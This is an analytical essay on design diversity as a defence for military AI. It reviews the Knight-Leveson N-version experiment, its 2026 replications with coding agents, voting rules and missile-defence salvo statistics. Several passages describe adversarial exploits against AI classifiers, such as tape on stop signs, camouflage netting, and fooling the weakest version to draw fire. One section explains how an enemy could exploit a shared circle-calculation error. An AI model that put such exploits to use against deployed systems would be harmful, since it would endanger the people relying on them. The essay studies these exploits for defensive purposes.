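# Design diversity as a defence against adversarial exploits of military AI

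## What diversity is meant to protect against

Design diversity is an engineering method for systems that must keep working even when one of their parts contains a mistake. The builder installs several components that do the same job but were made in different ways by different teams, rather than several copies of one component, in the hope that a mistake in one will not recur in the others. Aircraft makers and railway-signalling firms adopted the method when software began to run functions that lives depend on. Armed forces now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). A model that picks out tanks in drone footage is a computer file, and a military can copy it to ten thousand drones for almost nothing. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one drone can fool the rest in the same way, perhaps on the same day.

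*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. If such a weapon misidentifies its targets, it can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of its type, so Scharre wants militaries to consider the damage that all of these weapons could do if they began to fail together. Soldiers also make lethal mistakes, but they differ from one another, and thousands of them across a battlefield are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. An army loses this protection when copies of one program take over its soldiers' work.

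Scharre argues for the danger from how software spreads, and the military accidents in the report are smaller than the failures he warns about. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Branko Ruzic's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) applies the worry to modern AI, arguing that the Tornado failure was confined to one battery's identification system but would today recur at every node running the same model. The contrast is probably overdrawn. By Scharre's account, the Patriot's system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, so other batteries presumably had the same weakness. The people at the batteries prevented many more accidents because they could stop firing once they saw that something was wrong.

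### Exploits

An exploit is an input or action that an enemy chooses because it makes a system fail. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (feeding the system false data) and "behavioral hacking" (using a system's predictable habits to trick it into doing something). Only hacking requires a break-in. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a self-driving car can mistake for a green light. The Forge, an Australian defence website, gives military counterparts

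 such as misdirected strikes on land, attacks on radar in the air and attacks on sonar classifiers at sea.

How much of this would work in a war is disputed. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) looked at attacks that hide objects from detection algorithms and found many of them infeasible in the field. The attacker has to know a great deal about the model and get the altered object or signal in front of it, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide that don't involve machine learning. They think combining different sensors, sampling rates and image resolutions reduces the risk further.

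Laboratory success rates for adversarial exploits should not be read as battlefield rates. This weakens the case for diversity less than it might seem, because even a simple exploit can work against every copy of a model. If one model happens to miss vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an adversary can use that netting to hide from every drone running the model. It is also hard to keep a model secret in a large fleet. Some of ten thousand drones will come down in enemy-held territory, and the enemy can recover the model from any that carry it on board.

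### Spare copies and different versions

Redundancy means having more than one component, identical or different, that can do the same job. Identical spares protect well against wear and accident, since two sound pumps seldom break at the same time. They don't protect against design faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that copying a component copies its faults, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-mode failure. A trained model has no moving parts to wear out, so nearly everything that can go wrong with it is a fault that every copy shares.

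Identical copies also mislead their operators. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that when every copy makes the same error with high confidence, the operator mistakes their agreement for corroboration.

Identical copies of a program may not all fail together, however, because they rarely receive exactly the same input. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults cause failures only in a particular internal state, which the two machines did not share. When Ammann and Knight gave a program that had failed a slightly different input, it failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Ten identical drones that view a vehicle from ten angles may get some protection in this way, but less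 if the enemy's trick works from many angles, as a competent enemy will want it to.

Design diversity is redundancy in which the components, called versions, are deliberately different. In military AI, versions can differ in their model (architecture and training data), their modality (the physical kind of signal a sensor uses, such as visible light, infrared or radar) or their vendor. A second vendor is perhaps the easiest of these to buy but the least promising by itself, since two companies can train on the same data or adapt the same underlying model.

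*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) contains the most explicit proposal to mix AI systems. In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one where a component may do anything, including sending different false messages to different components. A classic result is that a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones, and a decision stands when 2f + 1 components agree on it. Four components can therefore tolerate one faulty component, and seven can tolerate two. deVadoss and Artzt would apply this to AI models that all receive the same input and vote on the answer. They want the models to differ in algorithm, architecture, training data, hardware and preferably vendor, because a bug common to all of them would defeat the scheme.

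The guarantee holds as long as no more than f of the 3f + 1 models are wrong. With four models, f is one, so a camouflage pattern that fools all four breaks the guarantee. The paper is a conceptual proposal, and the 3f + 1 rule can't be used to estimate how often all four models would be wrong together.

Josh Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (CNAS, 2025) is about interoperability, or whether autonomous systems from different programmes can work side by side. It does not present variety as a defence against exploits. It assumes the Pentagon will have a mixed force anyway, in which "reliability must emerge across a heterogeneous system", and focuses on the problem of disagreement between systems.

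### Hiding a target and faking one

Wallin's report opens with a fictional scene from 2035. Two loitering munitions from different manufacturers, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target, approach what may be a tank. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other, just as confidently, classifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming has cut both off from any human controller, and their batteries are running low. Diversity helps here because the disagreement shows that at least one drone is wrong. Two identical drones might have agreed and struck. However, these two still need some way to decide between their conflicting classifications.

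A voting rule turns several outputs into one decision. The right rule depends on whether the enemy wants to hide a real target or create a false one. In this example, three versions each report either a target or nothing, and the enemy's trick fools each version 20% of the time. The percentages below are illustrative and assume that the versions fail independently.

| The system acts if a target appears to | Versions the enemy must fool to hide a real target | Versions the enemy must fool to fake one | Chance of hiding | Chance of faking |
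|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one version | 3 | 1 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| at least two versions | 2 | 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| all three versions | 1 | 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |

With three identical copies that see the same input, every percentage in the table would be 20, so diversity can leave a force worse off than a single model if the rule does not suit the threat. More generally, if a system has N versions and acts when k of them report a target, the enemy has to fool N − k + 1 versions to hide a target and k versions to fake one. These two numbers add up to N + 1, so changing k strengthens protection against one kind of attack and weakens it against the other. Strengthening both requires more versions.

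In missile warning, a missed attack may be the worst outcome, so the natural rule is to accept any one version's report of a target. The enemy can then draw fire and empty the defender's magazines by fooling the weakest version. For a weapon that attacks without human approval, requiring all versions to agree looks safer, but the system will then overlook a tank if a single version fails to detect it.

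By Scharre's account, the Patriot battery that shot down an F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 had displayed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The crew brought the battery to readiness without realising that in its current mode this amounted to an order to fire. No enemy was involved, but an enemy who wanted to provoke such an accident would try to produce the same kind of false track. A rule requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor might have prevented the shootdown.

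Majority voting is the usual compromise, but it can make a system miss a target that one version has correctly identified. deVadoss and Artzt describe a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They present this as a success because the object in their example is a bag. If it were a person, the majority would have overruled the only module that was right. An enemy who wants to hide something from such a system only has to fool a majority of the versions.

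Counting votes also assumes that each voter looked at the evidence. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, three safeguards failed that Scharre describes as "separate, independent systems": the automatic identification, the friend-or-foe signal and the human operator who had to approve the shot. The operator approved it because the machine had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, so the approval added very little to the machine's classification. Army investigators later criticised a culture of trusting the system without question.

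### Four interceptors

Firing several interceptors at one missile gives less protection if they share a fault. The American Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to hit long-range missiles' warheads in space. In December 2010 the general who headed the Missile Defense Agency told a congressional committee that its chance of stopping a single missile was "well in the high 90s". George Lewis, in Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), worked out what this implied. The general's other remarks suggested four interceptors per target. If each has a 0.6 probability of hitting, independently of the rest, all four miss with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the defence succeeds about 97% of the time. Interceptors in their fielded configuration had at that point hit in two or three of five tests, depending on how one counts. Lewis added that a cause of failure common to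 all the interceptors would limit the system's chance of success, however many the defender fired.

In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) gives the chance of a kill as the chance that no common-mode failure occurs, multiplied by the chance of a kill when none occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared fault stops every interceptor in one engagement out of ten, and that the overall success rate of a single shot is still 0.6. Each interceptor then hits two times in three when the fault is absent (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6), and all four miss with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁴, or about 11%.

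| Interceptors fired | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 10% |

Testing interceptors one at a time would give the same 60% in both cases, as the top row shows, so a tester could not tell from that figure which column applied. The difference appears only in salvos, where it is fourfold with four interceptors and about 150-fold with eight.

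The one-in-ten figure is invented, but common faults have occurred. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, counts at least two. In one, thruster vibration upset the guidance system of the newer of two kill vehicles, the part that homes in on the warhead. This was a design flaw, and an earlier test had failed to expose it because a small part missing from the assembly made that test go wrong first. The other was a battery problem that emerged in 2013 under more demanding test conditions. It apparently affected both the older and the newer kill vehicle, and the agency announced a fix for every interceptor.

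These interceptors all belong to one family, so the example shows the harm sameness can do but doesn't measure what a mixed salvo would achieve. The battery case suggests that two variants that share a component may not count as two versions. Some common-mode failures also occur outside the interceptor. One of Wilkening's examples is misclassifying a warhead as a decoy. The defence then fires nothing at the warhead, so having four unrelated interceptor designs would help no more than having four copies of one. Diversity has to be built into the step that the enemy's trick exploits, which for most military AI is the classification of a sensor's signal.

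### Two probability models

Building versions separately does not make them fail separately. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in 1985, with a model that Littlewood and colleagues set out in full. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for one specification. For any given input, let θ be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and an input that trips up most teams has a high one. Now let two teams work in complete isolation. On any particular input their programs fail together with probability θ × θ, as independence would require. But nobody knows in advance which input will come, and averaging over the inputs gives

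probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result if failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which no realistic task satisfies. In this model, two isolated teams therefore always do worse than independence would predict.

The effect can be very large. Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs can fail together only on the hard 1%, where they do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they fail together on one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 that independence would give. The first program's failure indicates a hard input, which raises the chance that the second fails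 too from 0.1% to 10%. The second program is still worth having because it cuts failures tenfold, though the cut would be a thousandfold if failures were independent.

A second program does not guarantee a tenfold gain either. Littlewood and colleagues construct a small example with four possible programs and five inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, and both programs in a pair fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, that figure would be 0.0034%. When one program fails, the other also fails nearly two times in three.

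Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work by different methods. Managers can impose such differences, for instance by requiring different programming languages or test procedures, a practice known as forced diversity. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

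The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. Suppose that, in the example above, each method has its own hard 1% of inputs. If the two sets coincide, the programs fail together on one input in 10,000, as before. If the sets overlap by half, they fail together on one in 20,000, which is still fifty times the rate expected if failures were independent. If the sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together, and the covariance is slightly negative. So a pair can in theory fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify relying on this in a real application, but they thought it reasonable to expect different methods to do better than the same method used twice.

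How well diversity protects against common failures depends largely on where the hard inputs come from. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that teams who never meet may still have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and learned from the same reference books. The model represents these blind spots as inputs that are difficult for every team. Training data shared by two AI models would presumably have much the same effect.

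Both formulas describe a pair in which one correct version is enough. With majority voting, diversity can make the system less reliable. Suppose that versions A, B and C each fail on 2% of inputs, with A and B failing together on one 1%, B and C on another, and A and C on a third. The majority is then wrong on 3% of inputs, whereas a single version or three identical copies would be wrong on 2%. All three are never wrong at once, so a rule that acted on any one correct detection would never miss. Littlewood and Miller proved that such cases exist. A buyer who accepts a much less accurate second model because it is very different can also end up with more joint failures than two versions built by the better method would have produced.

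These averages cover inputs from ordinary use, but an enemy looks for the hard ones. Even for ordinary use, the models cannot give a figure for a particular pair of products. Estimating θ for a single input would require a large collection of programs that separate teams had built for the same task, and a defence ministry choosing between two vendors has only two. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that how far versions fail independently has to be measured, not assumed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured it in 1986 with 27 versions of one program.

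## The launch-interceptor experiment, 1986 and 2026

Software engineers call design diversity with a majority vote N-version programming. By the early 1980s, Swedish State Railways was using a two-program form of it to control signals around Gothenburg, turning the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Some advocates expected redundancy to make up for weaker programs, so that developers could spend less on testing each one, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on separately written programs rarely failing together, which no experiment before the launch-interceptor one had properly tested.

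Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and each student wrote a complete program alone. The task was a simplified anti-missile system from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results by rules supplied with the input, and unlocks the launch of an interceptor only if every relevant combination holds.

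The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with one another. They could consult any textbook, since two companies might well use the same one. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, all the students received the answer. Everyone wrote in Pascal. Knight and Leveson supplied a function for comparing decimal numbers to limited precision, because rounding differences had made correct programs seem to disagree in an earlier experiment with the same programming problem.

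Each student had fifteen worked examples for debugging. A finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Fifteen computers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases between May and September 1984. A 28th program, already tested on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

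Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test case if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong, even though only the launch decision would matter in use. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, the million cases would correspond to about twenty years of use.

### 1,255 coincident failures

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 of the million cases. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their programs were, and the lowest estimate was 75%.

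To test for failure independence, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more versions would fail on the same input by chance. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₇ be the versions' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum, over all 27 versions, of the chance that this version fails and the other 26 do not. What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability of a coincident failure. Over n tests the expected number is nP, and the distance between that and the observed number K, measured in standard deviations, is

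z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A z above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level. The experiment's 1,255 coincident failures (K) gave a z of 100.51. This implies an expected count of about 126 under independence, roughly a tenth of the number observed. In *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026), Derek Jones recalculated the expected count from the individual failure rates and got 127.

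The failures were more bunched than the tenfold excess suggests. Exactly two versions failed on 551 inputs, three on 343, and four on 242, and on two inputs eight of the 27 failed together. If versions with these failure rates failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together less than once in the million inputs, but they did so 704 times. This matters for voting because a third version can rescue a system only if it is still right when two others are wrong.

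The correlation is even clearer in single pairs of versions. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs (1,000,000 × 0.002297 × 0.000936). They failed together on 325. Version 3 failed on 0.23% of all inputs, but on 35% of the inputs on which version 20 failed. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them, so version 20 would have been useless as a backup to version 8.

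Other pairs failed almost independently. Version 22 failed more often than any other program, yet it failed together with version 6 on only 15 inputs, compared with 11 expected by chance. The overall excess of shared failures is therefore an average over clusters of programs that failed on the same inputs and pairs that rarely did. A buyer with two programs could not have told from 200 acceptance tests which kind of pair they had.

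### Shared geometry mistakes

The 27 programs contained 45 faults. Some were simple slips, such as typing the wrong array index. One such slip made a program fail 1,297 times, although the program had passed its acceptance test. N-version programming handles these slips well, because another programmer is unlikely to mistype the same letter in the same place. But roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these were mostly subtler.

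Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer works to limited precision, and the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. The cosine of 0.001 radians is 0.9999995, so a comparison that ignores differences below one part in a million would treat that angle as zero. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. A shared mistake therefore does not always produce many coincident failures.

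Another mistake was in checking whether three echoes lay in a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the echoes, which is zero if that echo is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

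Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from anything unclear or missing in the specification. Another research team had found ambiguities in the document during an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove them. Programmers who forget the 180-degree case have misunderstood geometry, and a clearer sentence about launch conditions would not have helped them. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss common misconceptions.

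Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code and found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. Certain special cases in the input were difficult for several parts of the solution, so programs could fail on the same input because of errors in different places. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a later analysis of 20 programs from a different experiment, also attributes coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors. Finding no common fault in a line-by-line comparison of two programs is therefore weak evidence that they will fail separately. The difficulty models that Eckhardt and Lee proposed a year before Knight and Leveson's paper predict such failures, because they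 require only that some inputs are hard for everyone.

### The critics and the reply

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students in Virginia and Irvine had worked casually, with too little testing and no proper rules for keeping the teams apart. They conjectured that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded somewhat heatedly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented the results.

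The programs in the 1986 experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, whereas those in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that this may be an unfair comparison of quality, since Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. As for isolation, some of their programmers lived 3,000 miles apart and had never heard of one another, and all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities.

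Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already done their own testing and that the acceptance test only screened programs for the experiment. Their better argument is that more testing might not have helped. In Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. If a case is easy for programmers to overlook, the people who write the tests will probably overlook it too.

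Joseph also argued that a voting system fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, so two versions that give different wrong answers should not count as a joint failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no usable output has also failed, and that a recount by individual outputs had given identical results. Joseph's objection does not apply to a yes-or-no decision such as whether to launch, because any two wrong answers are the same.

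The critics' evidence for their own process came from a flight-control experiment at UCLA with six programs. Its researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this is a count of faults, while a voting system depends on failures, and that nobody had tested the six programs for independence. They also thought the programs were too similar to provide much evidence about diversity. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter had something to compare. Builders of such systems face a dilemma, because versions that must match more closely for voting have less room to differ.

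Even after the reply, it remains a fair criticism that the experiment used a single problem, which students could solve in a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that the result might not extend to other programs. The rival experiments all used students and small programs too. The best support for extending the result came from a NASA team led by Eckhardt, which included Kelly. They studied 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one Avizienis preferred, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

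Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who calculate reliability by multiplying the failure rates of separate versions will greatly overestimate it. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

### Three ordinary programs or one good one

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between paying for three programs and paying for one of exceptional quality, and needs to know which option would fail less often. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued firmly for three programs, especially where failure is expensive. He argued that the versions are worth having even if they are not independent, as long as they fail together rarely enough that voting among them is more reliable than the single program the same money could buy.

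Knight and Leveson's data give this argument some support. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that a single program from the experiment failed on average 698 times in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed 37 times, a 19-fold reduction. The individual failure rates imply that three independent versions would have failed together about once in a million, a reduction of more than 600-fold. The actual gain was far smaller, but a 19-fold reduction is still hard to achieve by refining one program.

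Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the advantage is general. Hatton's long-run argument depends on voting becoming more valuable as the individual programs improve. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the 1986 set one at a time and recalculated the gain. The gain fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed the four worst, then rose to more than 40-fold after they had removed nine. This result broadly fits Hatton's expectation.

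The NASA programs showed the opposite pattern. Researchers had run them in six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, and voting tended to help least where the programs were already most reliable. In the condition where a single program failed 38 times in a million, voting roughly halved failures. In another, where a single program failed 6,387 times in a million, voting cut failures by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that neither experiment had been designed for this comparison. They concluded that nobody can predict which pattern a given project will follow.

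The 19-fold figure also compares a vote with an average program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten them, but they would have been hard to identify beforehand. A program with the average failure rate of 0.07% would pass the acceptance test of 200 random cases about 87% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that a program was flawless.

### Coding agents as the programmers

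For decades the main practical objection to N-version programming was cost, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have removed most of that cost, but the programs' failures may still be correlated. In a mailing-list message of 10 June 2026, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas recalled that Knight and Leveson had attributed shared errors to programmers' similar education. He suspected that language models might have a similar weakness, and hoped for more research before anyone relied on the technique for safety.

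*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used the original specification word for word, along with fifteen examples, the comparison function, the 200-case acceptance test, a million random cases and the same strict definition of failure. Five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

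Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 had not produced the required program, five crashed at once, and four ran but gave wrong answers. Most of the 48 were very reliable, and 27 never failed in the million cases. Most of the others failed a few hundred times. One failed 10,469 times, slightly more than the worst student program.

The failures were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). Most of the expected 115 comes from the one very bad program, which would often have failed alongside others by chance alone. This makes the excess of 3.7 times look milder than the tenfold excess of 1986. Among programs written in the same language, the excess ranged from 17 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

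| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Failures of the average program | 698 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected | 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |

All the failure counts are per million cases. The last row is the most surprising, because the average agent program failed less often than the average student program, yet a vote among three agents failed more often than a vote among three students. The comparison is loose because the random inputs in 1986 followed what people at Boeing considered a realistic pattern of use, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all possible inputs. Even so, voting cut failures 19-fold for the students and only threefold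 for the agents, because a large share of the agents made the same mistake.

### The circle error

Two of the fifteen launch conditions test whether three echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program therefore needs the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is below 90 degrees, but very different if the triangle is long and flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that those echoes do not fit.

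The mistake turned up in all three languages and in programs from several vendors. Ron and colleagues compared the failures of every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. When both programs came from the same agent system, 65% of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% when they came from different systems. Changing the language made just as little difference, since 55% of the pairs in different languages also matched exactly. A buyer who had chosen programs from two vendors in two languages might easily have ended up with two that failed on exactly the same inputs.

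Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Judging from their counts of matching pairs and failing trios, eighteen programs seem to have failed on the same 419 inputs, and sixteen of those failed on no others. This accounts for almost all of the voting results. A trio fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members have the circle error. That is true of 31% of the trios, so these inputs alone contribute an average of about 131 failures per trio.

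On average, 157 of a single program's 387 failures came from the shared error, and voting reduced that number to 131. The other 230 came from mistakes that few or no programs shared, mostly in the one very bad program, and voting removed almost all of them. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that voting protects against picking one unusually bad program, but voting did little against the mistake that many agents made. If more than half of the programs had contained that mistake, voting would have made the average worse.

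The shared error is more serious if an enemy can exploit it. The rate of 419 in a million applies to random inputs, but an enemy who knew about the circle error could try to arrange radar echoes in flat triangles on purpose. The trick would work on 18 of the 48 programs individually and on 31% of the trios, as often as the enemy used it, so voting adds little protection against this kind of attack. The trick would not always change the launch decision, which also depends on other conditions.

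The same programs would help more if a force spread them across its launchers without having them vote. If every launcher runs the same program, the trick works on all of them or none, depending on which program the force chose. With the 48 programs spread evenly, the trick would work on 18 of every 48 launchers. The average loss is the same, but the force no longer risks losing every launcher at once.

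Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for one smaller fault. The specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles to compare, and programs that used a different angle from the reference program failed on borderline cases. The explanation is less convincing for the circle error, because whether three points fit inside a circle has one clear answer, and the agents took a shortcut that gives a wrong one. Knight and Leveson's explanation for their students' errors, a gap in their understanding of geometry, fits the agents better. Jones, on Shape of Code, notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but he knows of no published study that settles the question.

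One result counts against diversity. All eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance test handled the million cases without a failure. A buyer who took every program from that vendor would therefore have had no failures, while mixing in two programs from elsewhere could have put the circle error in the majority. The buyer could hardly have known this in time, because a program with the circle error has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A million tests would easily have exposed the error, and they take little computing time for a program this small, but they require a reliable source of correct answers. Without one, disagreement between versions may be the only warning.

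Ron and colleagues used one problem and ran each combination of agent, model and language once, so another run would give somewhat different counts. Several of the 23 models also share a lineage, and all of them were probably trained on much of the same text.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with two tricky circle conditions might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested the same idea on 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions to each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination, which produced about 200,000 programs. The problems were neither so easy that nearly every program would pass nor so hard that nearly every program would fail. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on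 average, about twenty edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues threw out the 41% of programs that failed three basic checks and put the rest into groups of three or five that voted on each test.

They wanted to know how much of the possible benefit voting delivers, and a plain success rate cannot show that. Three excellent programs with identical weaknesses will score well as a group even though the second and third add nothing. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, therefore compares two improvements:

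redundancy effectiveness = (success rate with voting − average success rate of the members) / (success rate if failures were independent − average success rate of the members).

A program or a group succeeds on a problem only if it passes every test. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the success rate under independence from the share of tests that each member passes. They work out the chance that a majority would pass one test if the members failed independently, then multiply that chance across all the tests. The score is the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected under independence, so 1 means that voting did as well as independent failures would allow and 0 means that it gained nothing over single programs. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, actual voting solves 91% and independent voting would solve 95%, the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

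The measured share of the possible gain was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. The success rate was 88% for single programs, 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. The share hardly changed between three programs and five, so a buyer cannot expect to overcome correlation just by adding programs.

Diversity between models mattered most. When all the programs in a group came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. With at least two models, it was 0.44 for both sizes. Using only one programming language reduced effectiveness less, to 0.37, and the style of prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. The choice of models can therefore matter more than the decision to use more than one, and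 someone has to measure which models work well together.

Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs had passed the basic checks, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. This contradicts Hatton's conclusion, at least where one model is clearly better than the others. The set of models left out the largest of its time and included some fairly weak ones, so there were probably few good partners. Contest problems should otherwise favour independent errors, since they are short and precise, and models are less likely to misread them in the same way.

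The results on edge cases are more worrying for defence against an enemy, because an attacker looking for inputs that break a program would begin with these extremes, where different programs are most alike. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 72% did. The average strength of the effect, measured in standard deviations as in 1986, rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Part of that rise, but probably not all of it, comes from there being twice as many edge-case tests, because the statistic grows with the number of tests.

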